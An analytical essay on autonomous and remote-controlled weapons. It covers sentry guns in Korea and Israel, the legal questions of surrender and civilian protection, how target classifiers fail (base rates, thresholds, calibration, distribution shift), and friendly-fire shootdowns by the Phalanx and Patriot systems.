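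Samsung denied that its robots could fire on their own. It told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". A South Korean military spokesman, Kang Moon Ho, also said that a soldier must decide whether to fire, according to the Tribune-Review's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, but he would not say how the army was deploying the robots. The newspaper also cited experts who said that an operator might be able to hack into the robot and let it make the decision itself.

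Both accounts could be accurate. A gun that finds a person, tracks them and aims at them needs very little more to fire by itself, so the key may have been the only difference between the two modes. Years of headlines about killer robots had given Samsung and the army an obvious motive to deny an autonomous mode, and Velez-Green concedes that nobody can be sure. SIPRI's later survey found that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander. Soldiers probably used it that way, but what the software could have done without them is still unknown.

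Accounts differ even on the gun's location. Velez-Green wrote that South Korea had reportedly tested it in the DMZ in 2010 and now had several units in operation. According to SIPRI, the army never fielded it there because the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons in the zone. SIPRI says the army tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. Guns just south of the zone, pointing into it, would explain much of the disagreement, but neither account describes this.

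The dispute matters less now because another South Korean company, DODAAM, openly built what Samsung denied building. DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM told reporters that every customer used that mode. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, says that DODAAM and the South Korean military tested the autonomous mode extensively but that it is unclear whether the gun has ever fired autonomously outside tests.

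### Israel's remote guns

Press reports of the Israeli guns contain a similar confusion, sometimes within a single article. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first said that automatic sensors "would shoot anything" entering a 60-kilometre stretch of the Gaza border, then said two sentences later that a remote operator could authorise the shot. The weapon was Rafael's Sentry Tech, which Israeli soldiers call Roeh-Yoreh, or "See-Shoot". Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes it as 7.62 mm machine guns on towers along the fence, and says observers activate them from a command centre.

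JMCC, a Palestinian media organisation, relayed a *Jerusalem Post* report that the gun system had fired on four men near the Gaza border, killing two and wounding a third. The newspaper called the men terrorists.

Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* gives a much more detailed account, from 7 October 2023. Isabella Sanger, a lookout at the outpost, told Ynet that colleagues had reported all five guns out of action. She found one camera that still worked, fired a test round and got clearance to shoot at attackers who were fleeing after trying to escape in a stolen army vehicle. Her first shots missed. Another lookout told her to wait until they reached the fence, where she had a clear line of fire, and she killed them there. The gun supplied a camera and a trigger, but two people had to work out who the men were, where they were going and when to fire, and somebody else had to give permission.

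By November 2022 Israel had also put remote-controlled guns among civilians. The makers of turrets in Al Arub, in the West Bank, insist that a person always chooses the target and the ammunition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem objected that Israel was using the technology to control a civilian population, and that even sponge bullets can kill. Those objections would apply equally to a soldier standing on the same tower, so human control of the turret doesn't answer them.

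### Surrender and wounds

If one of these guns did fire by itself, it would have to recognise people it may not attack. The law protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are wounded or sick. A person can become *hors de combat* in seconds, long after the commander has switched the gun on.

States have not agreed on how soldiers signal surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms, but a soldier who has a broken arm or is carrying a friend would not surrender that way. The ICRC adds that sensors can have difficulty distinguishing a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Engineers can program systems to recognise more gestures, but a gesture's meaning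 depends on what happened just before it and what else is going on.

Wounds are harder still to recognise, because a wounded person may make no signal. The ICRC describes soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. Sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and motion, so they may not distinguish a wounded man crawling towards them for help from an attacker.

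If an army used many such guns and none could recognise surrender or injury, the guns would keep firing at people who were out of the fight. The ICRC thinks this could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Telling soldiers from civilians is difficult for a different reason, which is that a civilian can lose protection by taking a direct part in the fighting and regain it by stopping. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms. That would help with some mistakes, but it would not show that a soldier in uniform had surrendered or that a civilian had picked up a rifle. Article 36 also fears that designers will fall back on cruder markers such as age and sex. It cites the suggestion that US assessments of drone strikes could count "military-age" men as combatants, and asks what would stop someone from building the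 same assumption into a weapon.

### Restricted areas and warnings

Defenders of sentry guns reasonably propose using them only where there are no civilians. Velez-Green argues that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that anyone who gets within range is presumably a combatant. He would not put the same gun on the US–Mexican border, where most people who cross are no military threat. Some lawyers hold that a gun that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is always unlawful in autonomous mode, while others would allow it where nobody could reasonably expect civilians.

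Velez-Green's example is weaker than he suggests. He says that most North Korean refugees avoid the DMZ by travelling through China, but others try to cross it. According to StrategyPage, most of the people whom South Korean forces detect and warn off there are North Koreans trying to escape. When challenged, they usually identify themselves or turn back. A gun that treated every human in the zone as an enemy would often aim at someone seeking asylum. As in zones that armies declare closed, fences and minefields make crossings rarer, but they don't make the people who attempt them soldiers.

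An empty zone does nothing for the wounded or the surrendering either, since they are soldiers and belong there.

Warnings help more than critics tend to admit. A loudspeaker gives a lost farmer the chance to turn back and a deserter the chance to explain, and a machine can repeat the message all night in the same calm tone. But the person has to be able to hear, understand and obey the warning, which an unconscious soldier cannot do, and somebody has to interpret any answer.

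Judging by the SGR-A1's reported ranges, a human would usually have time to decide whether to attack. A person detected at two miles (3.2 km) and walking at 1.6 m/s takes 25 minutes to come within the gun's 800-metre range. At night, when detection starts at one mile, the person takes about eight minutes. Hills and fog would shorten these times, but a crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds. The case for letting a machine decide is therefore much weaker for a lone walker than for a missile.

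### Frightened soldiers and fast attacks

Human guards make terrible mistakes too, and Velez-Green lists exhaustion, low morale, fear and the desire for revenge as causes. George Lucas, an ethicist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told the Tribune-Review that a robot sentry would be a good thing if it were more careful than a Korean soldier to warn people and less likely to shoot the wrong person. Arkin suggested in the same article that robots might make more ethically correct decisions than human fighters.

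Both claims are conditional, and neither man offered evidence in the article that any existing gun meets the condition. A machine has the advantage of being able to wait because it doesn't fear for its life, but an operator in a bunker can wait too. A remote gun removes much of the fear but keeps the person's judgement, so most of this argument supports remote control rather than autonomy. Some fear can remain because operators may still be in danger, as the lookouts at Yiftach were when they worked inside an outpost under attack.

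Speed is the better argument for autonomy. Velez-Green worries that waves of attackers could hit several points at once and overwhelm operators who each watch several guns, and that snipers could escape while an operator is deciding. He thinks that guns able to cope with this would deter North Korea from attacking, and so make war less likely. In a mass assault, most of the people in front of the gun would be soldiers, but many would be wounded and some would probably be trying to surrender. The gun would therefore be firing without approval when it was most likely to shoot protected people. Velez-Green accepts that an operator with an off switch would probably be too late to save the first victims.

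### The dignity argument

Better sensors might one day deal with some of these problems, but even a perfect sensor would not answer the dignity argument, which objects to how the machine selects a person to kill. A weapon that targets people reduces them to a few measurements, and Article 36 argues that it then kills them as the source of a sensor signal rather than as people. This applies to soldiers as much as to civilians. The group quotes the ICRC's view that "it matters not just if a person is killed or injured but how". For this and other reasons, Article 36 wants a ban on weapons that target people, though its *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that a ban would not deal with every concern about autonomous weapons.

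One reply to the dignity argument is that the victim dies whether a person or a machine chooses the target, and would presumably prefer the weapon that makes fewer mistakes. This is persuasive if the machine does make fewer. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has to be willing to give up some lives for it, and its supporters should say how many deaths they would accept.

Another reply is that armies have never shown much respect for the people they kill. An artillery crew that shells a wood may know nothing about anyone in it. Article 36's distinction between choosing a place and choosing a kind of thing gives a partial answer, because somebody at least decided that those people, in that wood, were worth attacking at that moment. But the crew can know so little that the difference hardly seems to matter to the people in the wood. The dignity argument is stronger against a sentry gun,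 because the gun would replace a guard who could have looked at the person, shouted and waited for an answer.

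## How target classification goes wrong

The software that compares each track with the target profile is a classifier. It can label a harmless object or person as a target (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). Developers usually quote a rate for each mistake, but a commander who has just heard an alarm wants to know how likely that alarm is to be right. This depends heavily on how many harmless objects and people are nearby.

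### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a radar follows 10,000 tracks over a busy coast, and 10 of them are hostile. A classifier that flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Now suppose the defender closes the airspace, leaving 10 hostile tracks and 20 harmless ones. The same classifier still raises about 10 true alarms but flags only 0.2 harmless tracks on average, so 98% of its alarms are now correct.

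| Situation | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy airspace, 1% of harmless tracks flagged | 10 | 9,990 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Closed airspace, 1% flagged | 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Closed airspace, 20% flagged | 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 4 | 71% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. When real attacks are rare, he argued, the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) puts the calculation in terms of odds:

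odds that an alarm is right = (share of hostile tracks caught ÷ share of harmless tracks flagged) × odds before the alarm

The fraction in brackets is 99 in both airspaces. The odds before the alarm are about 1 to 1,000 in the busy airspace and 1 to 2 in the closed one. To make alarms in the busy airspace right 98% of the time, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000. Closing the airspace achieves the same accuracy without changing the software.

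Accuracy therefore depends on both the classifier and its operating envelope. This is a problem for the argument in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that regulators should control the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes. A regulator who examined only the algorithm would reach the same verdict for both airspaces, even though nine in ten alarms are false in one of them.

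A single accuracy figure is even less useful. The classifier labels 99% of tracks correctly in either airspace, but a program that labeled every track harmless would be right 99.9% of the time over the busy coast and never stop an attack.

Test data can also hide the problem. The drone-and-bird collection described in *EGD-YOLO* (2025) contains around 36,000 drones and 30,000 birds in its ordinary colour images, a sensible mix for training because the software needs many examples of both. With the same error rates as before, a classifier would be right in 99% of its alarms on that mix, but in only 9% at a coastal base with 1,000 birds for every drone.

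Sensors that run continuously also have many more chances to be wrong. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a drone detector that classifies one second of sound at a time. The researchers point out that a 1% false-positive rate means about 36 false one-second detections an hour. At that rate, if a drone is audible for one minute a day and the detector catches 92% of those seconds, it will produce about 55 true detections and 860 false ones a day. Merging neighbouring detections into one alarm or checking with a second sensor would help, and the researchers expect a practical system to use such measures.

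The harmless aircraft that remain in the closed airspace are probably harder to classify than the ones that left, but the calculation assumes they are equally easy. Pilots who got the message and had working equipment have gone elsewhere, so the aircraft still inside may be lost, damaged or out of radio contact, and may fly in ways that look hostile. If the classifier flags 20% of these harmless aircraft instead of 1%, only 71% of alarms are correct. Closing a zone still helps a great deal, but less than the calculation implies.

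### The threshold for firing

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the weapon may fire. The usual approach is to compare the expected harm from firing with the expected harm from holding fire. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this method for any decision where one mistake is worse than the other.

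Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_fp the cost of a wrongful shot, and C_fn the cost of a missed threat. Firing is a mistake only if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Holding fire is a mistake only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

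If a wrongful shot and a missed threat are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and falls to 10% if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot.

Fear of a missed attack raises C_fn, which lowers the threshold. If a base lost soldiers to a drone last week, its commander might now consider a missed threat eleven times as bad as a wrongful shot, which would put the threshold at 8.3%. In the busy airspace, 9% of alarms are correct. Because this is above the threshold, following the rule means firing at every alarm, and about 100 of every 110 targets will be harmless. This can happen even when the software works as designed and the commander's arithmetic is correct.

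The simple rule also favours firing too much, because it assumes that a shot always stops the threat. If the gun stops only half of the threats it fires at, firing avoids only half of C_fn, and a threshold of 10% rises to 18%. Shelters also raise the threshold, since an attack does less harm if everyone is under cover. Wrongly shooting at an airliner does far more harm than wrongly shooting at a small drone, so using one threshold for everything in the sky makes no sense.

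The formula's user must choose how much weight to give each kind of error. An army that set C_fp, the weight on wrongful shots, close to zero could justify shooting at almost anything. It would be tempted to choose a low value because missed threats harm its own soldiers, while wrongful shots harm strangers. The law limits this choice, since a commander's fear of the next attack does not override the presumption of civilian status.

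### Faults, look-alikes and silence

Some errors begin in the sensor. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested software that looks for drones in thermal images and found several such errors. In one recording, the contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera had adjusted it automatically, and the software lost a drone that was still plainly visible. In another, the software mistook text that the camera had added to the image for drones. Neither camera was broken, which shows that a camera can work as intended and still produce images that the classifier cannot handle.

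Other errors occur because different objects give similar sensor readings. Small drones and birds reflect radar about equally strongly, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). Engineers can often separate them by looking for the small frequency changes that spinning propellers add to the echo. In thermal images, a drone stands out only if it is warmer or colder than its background. In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the share of drones missed rose from 38% to 65% when the temperatures were close. The software in those tests also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones.

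Acoustic detectors also mistake other sounds for drones. When Reuter and colleagues tested their detector on recordings that contained no drones, it wrongly flagged 17% of the washing-machine segments, 16% of the chainsaw segments and 14% of the insect segments. A detection threshold that works at an empty airfield may therefore be useless beside a sawmill, or on a summer night when insects are loud.

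Identification signals can fail as well. A correct reply to an air defence system's electronic query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but failure to reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The equipment may have broken down, the crew may have set the wrong code, or the aircraft may be civilian and not carry military equipment.

Suppose there are 200 harmless aircraft in the area and one enemy, and that 2% of the harmless ones fail to reply to an identification query. If the enemy doesn't reply either, four of the five silent aircraft are harmless. Asking again helps only if the failure was momentary. If a pilot's radio is dead, ten unanswered queries are barely more informative than one, and software that counted them as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the probability that the aircraft is an enemy.

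### Conditions missing from the training data

Learned classifiers are also limited by the examples their developers gave them. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference in distribution between the training data and the data after deployment. Snow on the ground, a new camera, or an enemy vehicle that nobody had photographed can cause it.

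The usual tests of such software do little to reveal the problem. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes how developers commonly split one dataset at random, then train on one part and test on the other. Both parts come from the same places, cameras and weather, so a good result shows only that the classifier works under the conditions covered by its training data.

Military developers may not have real training examples of the targets they care about. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten classes of target, then tested them on measured images. According to the paper, even a higher viewing angle, which shortens the shadows in a radar image, might be enough to shift the images away from the training data.

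A thermal imaging study by Lenhard and colleagues, mostly at the German Aerospace Center, shows how large the effect can be. They trained the same widely used detection model on different collections of thermal footage, then tested each version on every collection. The largest collection, CST, has 220 sequences filmed by drones and rotating cameras over towns, mountains, forest and water. Another contains footage of flying drones filmed from another drone, with false colours showing heat.

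The version trained on CST missed 54% of the drones in new CST footage, and 3% of its alarms were false. On the drone-to-drone footage, it missed 99.9% of the drones, and nearly 98% of its alarms were false. A version trained at a harbour in Hamburg also missed practically every drone there, but none of its alarms were false, so it would have looked perfect if judged only by its false alarms.

False alarms also rose in the other direction. When other versions were tested on CST, up to 76% of their alarms were false, although the figure for the Hamburg version was only 14%. The false colours may explain some of the failures, but the collections also differed in viewing angle and scenery, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

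Two cameras had filmed the same drone flights, so they could be compared more closely. A detection model trained on the first camera's footage worked almost as well on the second camera's footage as a model trained on the second's. In the opposite direction, the overall detection score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Replacing a camera with a similar one can therefore invalidate an old test result. Changing the detection model mattered less than changing the training data. On the CST test, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across seven models trained on CST, and from 0.13 to 0.75 across five sets of training footage.

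The background was important even within one collection:

| Background | Drones missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

A camera that guards a harbour mouth would become much worse at classifying targets if its crew turned it to face the town, because the background would change. A limit on the weapon's location or direction determines both who is in front of it and the background against which the classifier must distinguish targets.

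These results are weak evidence of how often a particular military system fails. The researchers used public footage with some faulty labels and tested detection on single images, whereas a real system can follow an object over many images and check it with radar. But CST contains about one drone per image, and at a site where drones appear once a month, a far larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

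The effect of weather on drone detection is hard to study because nobody can film the same flight in both sunshine and snow. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) used computer-generated city scenes, keeping the drone, camera and buildings in place and changing only the season and weather. They tested detectors that had not been trained on bad weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of alarms that were false hardly changed. Falling leaves caused more false alarms but had little effect on overall accuracy.

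The researchers treat such weather as part of a detector's operational design domain, a term familiar from driverless cars. Training on the bad-weather scenes helped, but unevenly. On one set of real photographs, the share of drones the detectors missed fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but the share of alarms that were false rose for six of the seven models. On another set, the detectors located drones more accurately but missed about as many as before. The researchers say they lacked real footage from a wide range of bad weather, so the benefit in an actual snowstorm is unproven.

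The acoustic detector did better on false alarms. Reuter and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of background sound from their own microphones, then kept that setting. The rate stayed at about 1% on street recordings from elsewhere and was about 2% on a broad collection of everyday sounds. Detection declined more. A version first trained to recognise sounds in general detected 92% of drone segments recorded with familiar equipment and 78% of those from other sites and microphones. More varied training raised the 78% to about 82%.

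Distance reduced detection even with familiar equipment. The version with the most varied training detected 99% of segments within 50 metres, 52% between 100 and 150 metres, and 3% between 150 and 200 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in ten seconds, which leaves little time to decide. Using two seconds of sound instead of one raised detection at 100 to 150 metres to 68%, but took a second longer.

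In the weather and sound tests, changed conditions mostly caused missed drones rather than false alarms. Bad weather could still endanger civilians indirectly, because a crew that keeps missing drones will want a more sensitive setting, and greater sensitivity brings more false alarms. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, for example, dividing images into small tiles to find distant drones reduced the share of the smallest drones missed from 74% to 43%, but raised the share of alarms that were false from 24% to 43%.

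### Scores that are too confident

The firing rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated detector's predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Many learned classifiers are poorly calibrated even under familiar conditions. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites an influential study by Guo and colleagues, which concluded that deep neural networks are systematically overconfident. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found the same in uncorrected 3D object detectors.

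An overconfident classifier lowers the effective firing threshold without the commander knowing. Suppose the commander sets the threshold at 90%, accepting that up to one in ten shots at the borderline will be wrongful. If tracks that score 95% are really hostile only 60% of the time, the weapon will fire at all of them, and four in ten of those shots will hit something harmless.

Engineers can often correct the confidence scores with a simple adjustment after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make the scores less extreme. To choose the constant, engineers need labelled examples from the conditions in which the system will work, and an army about to deploy somewhere new may have none.

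Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, tested how well such a correction holds when conditions change. They calibrated image classifiers on familiar data, then tested them on unfamiliar data using a standard measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For handwritten and printed digits, the gap grew from 1.5 to 16 percentage points when the digits came from a different source. For a classifier that had learned everyday objects mostly from photographs, it grew from 1.5 to 56 points when the test images were sketches.

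The last figure is an extreme case, because a sketch differs from a photograph much more than images from two thermal cameras differ from each other. Dong and colleagues also proved that scores stay calibrated after a shift if the inputs that receive a given score are, on average, as likely to belong to the predicted class as before. But a weapon's crew could check this only with correctly labelled examples from the new place.

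Even a perfectly calibrated classifier becomes overconfident if harmless objects are much more common in the field than in the training data. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of drones and birds, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a drone. At a site with 999 birds for every drone, those odds become 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. Engineers can correct for this easily if they know the real proportions, but an enemy tries to keep the number of hostile drones secret.

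### Deliberate deception

An enemy can try to make a threat look harmless, or make harmless things look like threats so that the defender wastes ammunition or shoots the wrong target. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the disturbances that radar classifiers need to withstand, as well as ordinary problems such as partly hidden targets and vehicles seen from an unusual angle.

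Deception differs from those ordinary problems because the errors are not random. A 1% error rate is an average over the cases in a test. If an enemy discovers what the misclassified 1% have in common, it can design every later attack to share that feature, and the test average will no longer predict how often the system fails.

Developers can harden a classifier by including deceptive examples in its training. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) does this for heat images, using the fact that some kinds of object are usually warmer than others. Its method made the detectors more robust but somewhat less accurate on normal images, and it helped less where those temperature relationships were unstable, as they can be in extreme heat or cold. A commander who uses such a detector accepts lower everyday accuracy in exchange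 for protection against only the kinds of deception its developers anticipated.

### Declining to classify

One remedy is to let the system decline to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention or selective classification. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines coverage as the percentage of cases for which the classifier has to give an answer. Lower coverage generally means fewer errors among the remaining answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for abstention. If conditions can change in any way, nobody can guarantee good performance without either assuming something about the change or letting the system withhold some answers.

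Allowing a system to abstain can greatly raise its firing threshold. If a wrongful shot carries a penalty of 10 and a missed threat a penalty of 90, a system that can only fire or hold fire should fire when the probability p that a track is a threat exceeds 10%. Suppose the system can also refer the track to a person who will identify it correctly, with a penalty of 4 for the lost time and attention. Referral is then better than holding fire when p × 90 is more than 4, and better than firing when (1 − p) × 10 is more than 4. The system should therefore hold fire when p is below 4.4%, refer the track when p is between 4.4% and 60%, and fire by itself only when p is above 60%.

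| Cost of a referral | Refer between | Fire without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% and 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 4.4% and 60% | 60% |
| 9 or more | Never | 10% |

The penalty for a referral depends mainly on how much time is left. It is tiny when a person walking towards a sentry gun is still twenty minutes away. For a mortar shell a few seconds from impact, a late answer is as bad as no answer, so the penalty may exceed 9, in which case abstention has no benefit. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer gets the right answer. If the reviewer merely accepts the machine's label, the referral adds delay without adding protection.

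Abstention also passes the base-rate problem on to the crew. In the busy airspace, suppose the system leaves 300 of the 10,000 tracks unclassified, including 90 of the 100 false alarms and 3 of the 10 hostile tracks. The share of the system's alarms that are correct rises from 9% to about 41%, but the crew must now find the 3 hostile tracks among the 300 doubtful ones. Spread over a day, these would arrive about once every five minutes, but during an attack the crew may get dozens at once.

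The hardest question is whether the system will abstain when it should. A classifier that relies on its own confidence will not abstain on an unfamiliar object that it wrongly scores at 0.99. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes other methods that measure how far an input lies from the training examples, and reports that few studies had tested abstention under changed conditions.

If the method works, it will abstain most often when conditions are worst. Engineers might set a threshold in clear weather so that the system classifies 97% of objects, then find that it classifies only half of them in fog. The crew would have to identify the rest, and they might not be able to see through the fog either.

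## Wrongful engagements and their causes

A wrongful engagement is the use of force against something the weapon's users never meant to attack. A classification error can lead to one, but there are usually other protections before a weapon fires, such as an electronic query to the aircraft, a rule about what the crew may shoot at, or a person at a console. A wrongful engagement occurs only when all of these have failed or were absent. The best-documented cases involve air defences that shot at their own side's aircraft, because armed forces investigate the loss of their own pilots carefully and sometimes publish their findings.

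### The A-6 and the ship's gun, 1996

The simplest case involves the Phalanx, the naval gun that the Army adapted for base defence. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft was towing a gunnery target past the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri. The ship's Phalanx shot the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots under clear skies, and the gun was firing 50 rounds a second.

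The day after the shootdown, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official had said a mechanical problem might be to blame. Japan's naval chief later said that the crew had made an error and the gun had not malfunctioned, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*. The official inquiry blamed two officers. It found that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

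A rough calculation shows why the timing of that order mattered so much. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, and the Phalanx opens fire at about two miles. If the jet flew almost directly over the ship, it came within the gun's reach first and took about 18 seconds to arrive overhead. During those seconds, the gun could hit only the crewed jet. The target came within reach about five seconds after the jet had passed, when the jet was flying away and no longer fitted the gun's profile of an approaching threat. Waiting about 23 seconds, until the target was within reach, would probably have been enough to avoid firing on the jet.

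A Japanese official said the tow cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the target would then have been just over half a second behind the jet, and no officer could have timed an order to separate them. The American figure is easier to believe, since nobody would sensibly fly that close in front of a target for live ammunition. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry, puts the distance at 5.5 to 6 km, which would have given the crew even longer to wait.

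The published accounts leave some doubt about whether the crew or the gun selected the jet as a target. The War Zone writes that the crew got the jet in their sights, which would mean they selected it. In automatic mode, the gun could have selected it after an early order, because a jet on that course could pass the same speed and direction checks as a missile. Either way, the limit in force was a procedure that required a person to check where the jet was, and that person skipped the check. A time limit that barred the gun from firing until the aircrew reported that the jet was clear would have prevented the accident.

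A similar accident had happened earlier, in September 1994, when the Phalanx on the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung shot down a Learjet during a rehearsal for another exercise. A contractor was flying the jet as a target tug. All four people on board died, and investigators again found a series of human errors.

### The RAF Tornado, 2003

The Patriot missile system covers a far larger area than a close-in gun. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's public summary of the inquiry, sets out the causes in more detail than most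 militaries allow.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and could not see the aircraft itself. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. The icon for this track indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. Such missiles home in on a radar's transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. They had about one minute to decide. They queried the track electronically, got no reply and launched.

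The computer had assigned the label based on the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Militaries call this system of queries and replies identification friend or foe (IFF). Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight at the appropriate times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew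 could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which could have given the battery a second chance to recognise the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, though it may not have been decisive, because a power failure could have prevented both kinds of reply.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. This meant that the battery was working on its own, cut off from other units, not that the weapon fired without a human. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning.

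Planners had made matters worse by setting return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were and which arcs their missiles covered. The Tornado's crew flew into danger because they correctly followed the published speed and height rules.

The American and British accounts emphasise different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the battery had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder (Hansard, 2004). The British account is more convincing. Some friendly aircraft will always fail to respond to identification signals, and Patriot's criteria should have allowed for that. If the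 crew followed the rules, as both sides agree, the shootdown is evidence that the rules were inadequate.

The board also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have relabelled it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This made sense from the crew's position, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed them while they waited for more evidence. The safer remedy would have been to stop the computer from applying the missile label so easily.

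### The Navy F/A-18, 2003

Later in the same invasion, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation traced the shootdown to the operators at two Patriot batteries. The findings took more than 20 months to come out. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators personally responsible.

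The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. According to its public summary, Patriot classified one aircraft, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. A second battery may add little protection, because crews who use the same software and look at the same kind of icon can easily make the same mistake.

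Patriot had no assigned air defence role in Iraq. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, so on paper the operating envelope already excluded both aircraft. The limit on target type failed because it applied to the computer's classification, and it no longer protected a jet once the computer had classified it as a missile. A "missiles only" rule therefore limits a weapon to whatever its software classifies as a missile.

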